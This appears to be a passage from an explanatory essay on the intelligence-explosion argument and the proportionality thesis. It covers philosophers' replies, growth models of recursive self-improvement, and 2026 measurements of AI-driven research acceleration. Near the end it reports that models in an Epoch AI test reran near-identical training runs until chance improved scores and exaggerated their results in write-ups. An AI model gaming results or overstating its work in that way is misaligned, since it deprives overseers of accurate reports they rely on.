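In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, Dennett (2012) praises the article as a cunningly constructed mystery story. By Chalmers's account, most of Dennett's commentary is about consciousness, and it makes only one concrete objection to the explosion argument. Dennett says that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so a rise to AI++ on it would still matter enormously.

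This defends the importance of the conclusion, but Dennett's objection also affects the premises. Chalmers's more careful version of the argument needs both a capacity that amplifies itself and a capacity that people care about. A human-centred measure is a natural choice for the second but may be a poor one for the first, because skill at the tasks humans value might have little to do with skill at building minds.

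Again by Chalmers's account, Aleksander argued that existing AI was far from the human level, and that designing anything beyond that level would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that he had allowed centuries for human-level AI. He added that engineers could emulate a brain before they understood it, then develop the theory by experimenting on the copy. Machine learning and artificial evolution might avoid the need for self-knowledge altogether.

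These are good answers for the first machine, but they are less helpful for a long series of machines, because the proportionality thesis is about how much a designer's intelligence contributes. If each new machine came out of a blind search, a brilliant designer might do little better than a mediocre one. The thesis is more plausible if designers understand what they are building, so Aleksander was right to ask how much they would have to understand.

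The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord ranked systems by what they can compute in principle. An ordinary computer, even with unlimited time and memory, can compute only what a Turing machine can. Bringsjord argued that no such system could create one that computes more, and concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. He also held that human minds can compute more than a Turing machine can, and that AI therefore could not even match them.

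Chalmers replied that this ranking has little to do with intelligence in the usual sense. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein might all belong to the same computational class, which would leave plenty of room for AI+ and AI++. He also saw little reason to place humans above the Turing level. If they are above it, natural processes in the brain presumably put them there, and engineers might be able to use the same processes in a machine. The first reply is enough to defeat the main argument, because a machine could cure diseases and design better computers without moving up a class. Bringsjord's classes and the ranking of idealised machines by ordinals both measure something real, and a designer cannot build a machine that ranks above itself on either.

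### The superteacher

Chalmers ends his discussion of the argument with a comparison from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who noted that what holds for designing machines might also hold for teaching people. Chalmers turned this into a parody of Good. A superteacher is a teacher whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers. Chalmers concludes in the parody that a "teaching explosion" would certainly follow.

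The parody includes the condition that Good left out, because existing teachers train the superteacher. It therefore works about as well as the original for the first generation. But few people would expect the explosion, and Chalmers suggests some reasons. Perhaps nobody can train a superteacher. Even if someone can, a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain would probably bring diminishing returns. Chalmers accepts that machine design may differ from teaching in these respects, but does not work out how.

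One difference is that software, as Hutter notes, takes almost no resources to copy once someone has developed it. A human pupil has to spend years learning what the teacher knows, and may never acquire much of the teacher's skill. A program that can copy itself can produce a system as intelligent as itself, so any improvement it makes to the copy takes it past the takeoff point. This removes the danger that each generation will be a little worse than the last, but it does not guarantee that the improvements will be large or stay the same size, as the proportionality thesis requires.

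The other difference is that a designer can change the learner. Teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have, while a machine designer can add memory, enlarge a neural network or replace it with something else. How much this helps depends on the resources available. A machine that could only retrain a network of fixed size would be in much the same position as a teacher and would eventually reach the limit of what that network can learn.

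## How did the thesis become a question about returns on reinvestment?

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers asked whether a gain of δ in intelligence yields a gain of δ in the systems that a machine can design. Yudkowsky made this the central question of his 2013 report and broadened it. He asked how much further improvement a machine would get by putting its improved intelligence back into improving intelligence, whether by finding more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. The proportionality thesis is one possible answer, that the returns don't shrink. Yudkowsky wanted people on every side to state the curve they expected, so that they could test it against evidence such as human evolution and the history of chess programs.

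### Yudkowsky's multiplication factor

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a nuclear pile. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially.

In the first pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. Without that delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each generation lasts as well as on the return per generation.

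Yudkowsky offers the pile as an illustration, not as evidence. He describes three possible outcomes for AI and gives an argument for each.

If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For many computing tasks, each further step in performance takes exponentially more work, so a machine that invests work *w* gets a return of only log(*w*). Reinvesting that return gives log(*w* + log(*w*)). If *w* is 100, the return rises only from 4.61 to 4.65 (using natural logarithms), and further rounds add almost nothing. People might build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it was not worth the money, because millions of them would get little more done than one.

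If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". People have long reinvested their discoveries in making more discoveries, and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially. On this view, AI would gradually raise the growth rate, and each system would contribute at most a tiny share of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson.

If *k* is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky points out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also notes that an AI could reinvest its discoveries in a larger or faster brain, which humans have never been able to do. The evolutionary evidence suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder for natural selection to find, but it is weaker evidence of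 how hard they would be for a designer to find. The possibility of reinvestment does not show how much an AI could improve by it.

Yudkowsky never defines *k* exactly for intelligence, but it could be defined as each generation's gain divided by the gain before it. Chalmers's δ for δ then makes *k* exactly 1. If *k* is a half, the gains halve each time and add up to twice the first one. If *k* is 0.99, they add up to a hundred times the first one, so a process that eventually fizzles could still raise intelligence a lot.

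In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the rate at which intelligence improves as a fraction. The numerator is the effort applied to improving it, weighted by quality, and the denominator is recalcitrance, which is how much effort one more unit of intelligence takes. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Bostrom also relies on a proportionality thesis. He expects that once AI systems do most of this work, any gain in their capability will bring a proportional gain in effort.

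### From levels to rates

Chalmers links the intelligence of a designer to the intelligence of the best system it can design. Bostrom's fraction links the state of AI at a given moment to a rate of progress, and so do the growth models that economists have since applied to AI. Ord gives their usual form:

dA/dt = kAʳ

*A* is some measure of AI capability, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time. The constant *k* scales this rate and is unrelated to Yudkowsky's *k*. The exponent *r* matters most because it determines how much progress speeds up as capability rises. When *A* doubles, progress becomes 2ʳ times as fast.

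Exact proportionality corresponds to *r* = 1. If every generation takes the same time and raises *A* by 10%, a system twice as capable makes twice as much progress in that time, and growth is exponential. If every generation instead adds a fixed number of points, progress does not depend on *A*, so *r* is 0 and growth is linear. The two versions of Chalmers's thesis, one about ratios and the other about differences, therefore imply different growth curves.

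The table shows how long a hundredfold rise would take if *A* starts at 1 and initially rises by 0.1 a year.

| r | Type of growth | Years to a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Slower than linear | about 50,000 |
| 0 | Linear | 990 |
| ½ | Quadratic | 180 |
| 1 | Exponential | 46 |
| 1.2 | Hyperbolic, infinite after 50 years | 30 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic, infinite after 10 years | 9.9 |

When *r* is between 0 and 1, returns diminish in the sense that doubling capability less than doubles progress. Capability still grows without limit, but more slowly than exponentially. Under the earlier square-root rule for design capacity, the series stalled 21% above its starting point because the rule limited the capability of the system a designer could build. In the growth model, the square root limits how much a system adds to existing capability, and that amount is always greater than zero.

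A critic can therefore accept diminishing returns and still expect a hundredfold rise, but a defender can't count on it happening soon. The model also doesn't rule out a stall in progress. Ord notes that it has no ceiling because it uses a simple power of *A*, and that more flexible equations can easily level off.

The value of *r* depends on how research works. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995,

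dA/dt = pL^λ A^(1−β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *p* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0, and is higher when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that *A* measures its efficiency, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. If *C* is the computing power available, then *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

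dA/dt = pC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With *C* held constant, this is the original equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.2.

Some authors instead use *r* for λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research labour. In the same example, λ/β is 1.5. Both measures pass 1 when λ equals β, but their values are not otherwise comparable.

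Ord warns that this is not really a model of an intelligence explosion. If *A* is efficiency, growth in *A* means the same computers do more work, perhaps by running more copies of a system, but no copy has to become more intelligent. Hutter's doubts about a society with fixed computing power could therefore be right even if *r* were well above 1.

### How long does each generation take?

The oldest argument of this kind concerns speed alone. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the speed explosion in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and that human-level AI systems start doing the work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The total is

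2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In Chalmers's combined version, each new machine is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. An infinite number of doublings would fit into four years, so both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level by then. He accepts that physical limits would stop this at some point.

Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for such growth when improvement comes in separate generations. Capability goes to infinity in a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Generation times can keep shrinking and still have an infinite total, as they do if they last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, starting at 1 year, the total never exceeds two years.

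Small gains can add up to infinity in a finite time if the rounds shorten quickly enough. Gains of 1, then ½, then ⅓ and so on are enough, because their sum has no upper limit. If every round takes the same time, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains get. The table's dates for when hyperbolic growth becomes infinite therefore depend on treating improvement as continuous, with no wait between one system and the next.

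Chalmers's conclusion requires only AI++, a finite level, and how long each generation takes determines whether reaching it "soon after" is realistic. Forty-nine generations of 10% improvement take 24.5 years at six months each, but under 4 years if the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

The faster schedule soon becomes absurd, however, because its forty-ninth generation would have to design, build and test a successor in less than a millionth of a second. If no round could take less than a month, the same series would last about seven and a half years.

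Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but better methods for its initial training take months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. He thinks growth could speed up while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a fast exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Growth limited in this way would still not be safe, because if AI made research only ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

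### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad doubts that growth would stay fast for long enough. He reads Good as assuming that general intelligence is a clear concept that applies to machines. He is willing to grant this, and also that machines may approach human intelligence, because he thinks the argument fails on growth. In his view, Chalmers has to show that returns will not diminish until after many rounds of improvement. Steady percentage growth may also be too slow for an explosion, since at 2% a year intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold.

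One of Thorstad's reasons is that ideas get harder to find, in both chip-making and drug research. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Companies kept up the pace by using vastly more labour and money, which Thorstad thinks they could not do indefinitely.

He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. New hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and a delay in any one could hold up the rest. Physics sets further limits. Some transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and pushing more energy through a chip eventually overheats it.

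Thorstad adds that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is good evidence against treating hardware as a measure of intelligence, but weaker evidence about how fast intelligence grows, because a linear rise on one scale can be an exponential rise on another, as with chess ratings.

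Recent growth models address the argument that ideas get harder to find. Ord describes work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), and by Davidson and other colleagues (2026), that builds on Jones's equation or considers similar feedback loops. In Jones's equation, β already represents this growing difficulty, but *r* can still exceed 1 if AI does the research, because better AI also supplies more research labour. The semiconductor industry had to hire more people to keep up its pace, whereas a sufficiently efficient AI could produce the extra labour itself. To rule out accelerating growth, Thorstad would have to show that ideas get harder to find faster than the extra labour can compensate.

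This answers the claim that diminishing research productivity is enough to prevent an explosion. It does not show that λ is greater than β for AI research, or would stay greater over many rounds. The simple model also leaves out bottlenecks. If progress depends on experiments that need more chips, extra AI researchers may spend much of their time waiting. Eth and Davidson considered systems that shorten their own training time, but did not suggest that such improvements could continue for ever.

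Bales and colleagues share Thorstad's wish for more evidence but think the proportionality thesis is less outlandish than he suggests. A 10% more intelligent system might contribute indirectly, by giving human engineers ideas that lead to a better successor after years of trial and error. This possibility makes the thesis easier to believe but weakens the case that an intelligence explosion would be fast.

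### Two measurements from 2026

AI now does part of the research that improves AI, so people no longer have to discuss returns entirely in the abstract. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data on its models, training and staff. The work took eleven weeks and included interviews with about fifteen employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

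METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times that pace. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

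This is evidence that better AI can make the next improvement come sooner, as an argument about reinvestment requires. But METR measured the pace of a company in which people and AI work together, and such a company could build the same system in half the time without any increase in design capacity.

The doubling does not give a value for *r* either. If capability had risen tenfold while its percentage growth rate doubled, and nothing else had changed, *r* would be about 1.3, whereas a thousandfold rise would put it at about 1.1. To choose between these values, researchers would need a capability scale on which ratios such as "tenfold" are meaningful, and would have to separate the effect of better AI from the effects of more staff and computing power.

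*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that comes closer to measuring what AI can design without people. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training, and gave each 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. It compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

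Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after Epoch adjusted for Sol's slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups exaggerated their results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, still did not match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea remains difficult for a model even when it doesn't have to come up with the idea itself.

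The two results are compatible. An AI can greatly speed up a team by writing code and running experiments, even if it can't reliably complete a research project without that team. The Epoch result suggests that these models' unaided design capacity was still limited, at least with that budget. But the models were trying to improve one part of the training process, not to build a complete successor, and their failure to match one human discovery does not show how design capacity changes as intelligence rises.

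A direct test of the proportionality thesis would give several AI systems of different intelligence the same resources and ask each to build the best successor it could. Researchers would score the designers and their successors on the same scale and check whether a designer that scored 10% higher produced a successor that scored at least 10% higher. Bales and colleagues point out that ranking the systems would not be enough. Even with a good scale, the test would cover only the systems researchers had already built, and Ord shows that returns over a limited range can't establish whether growth will become explosive later.
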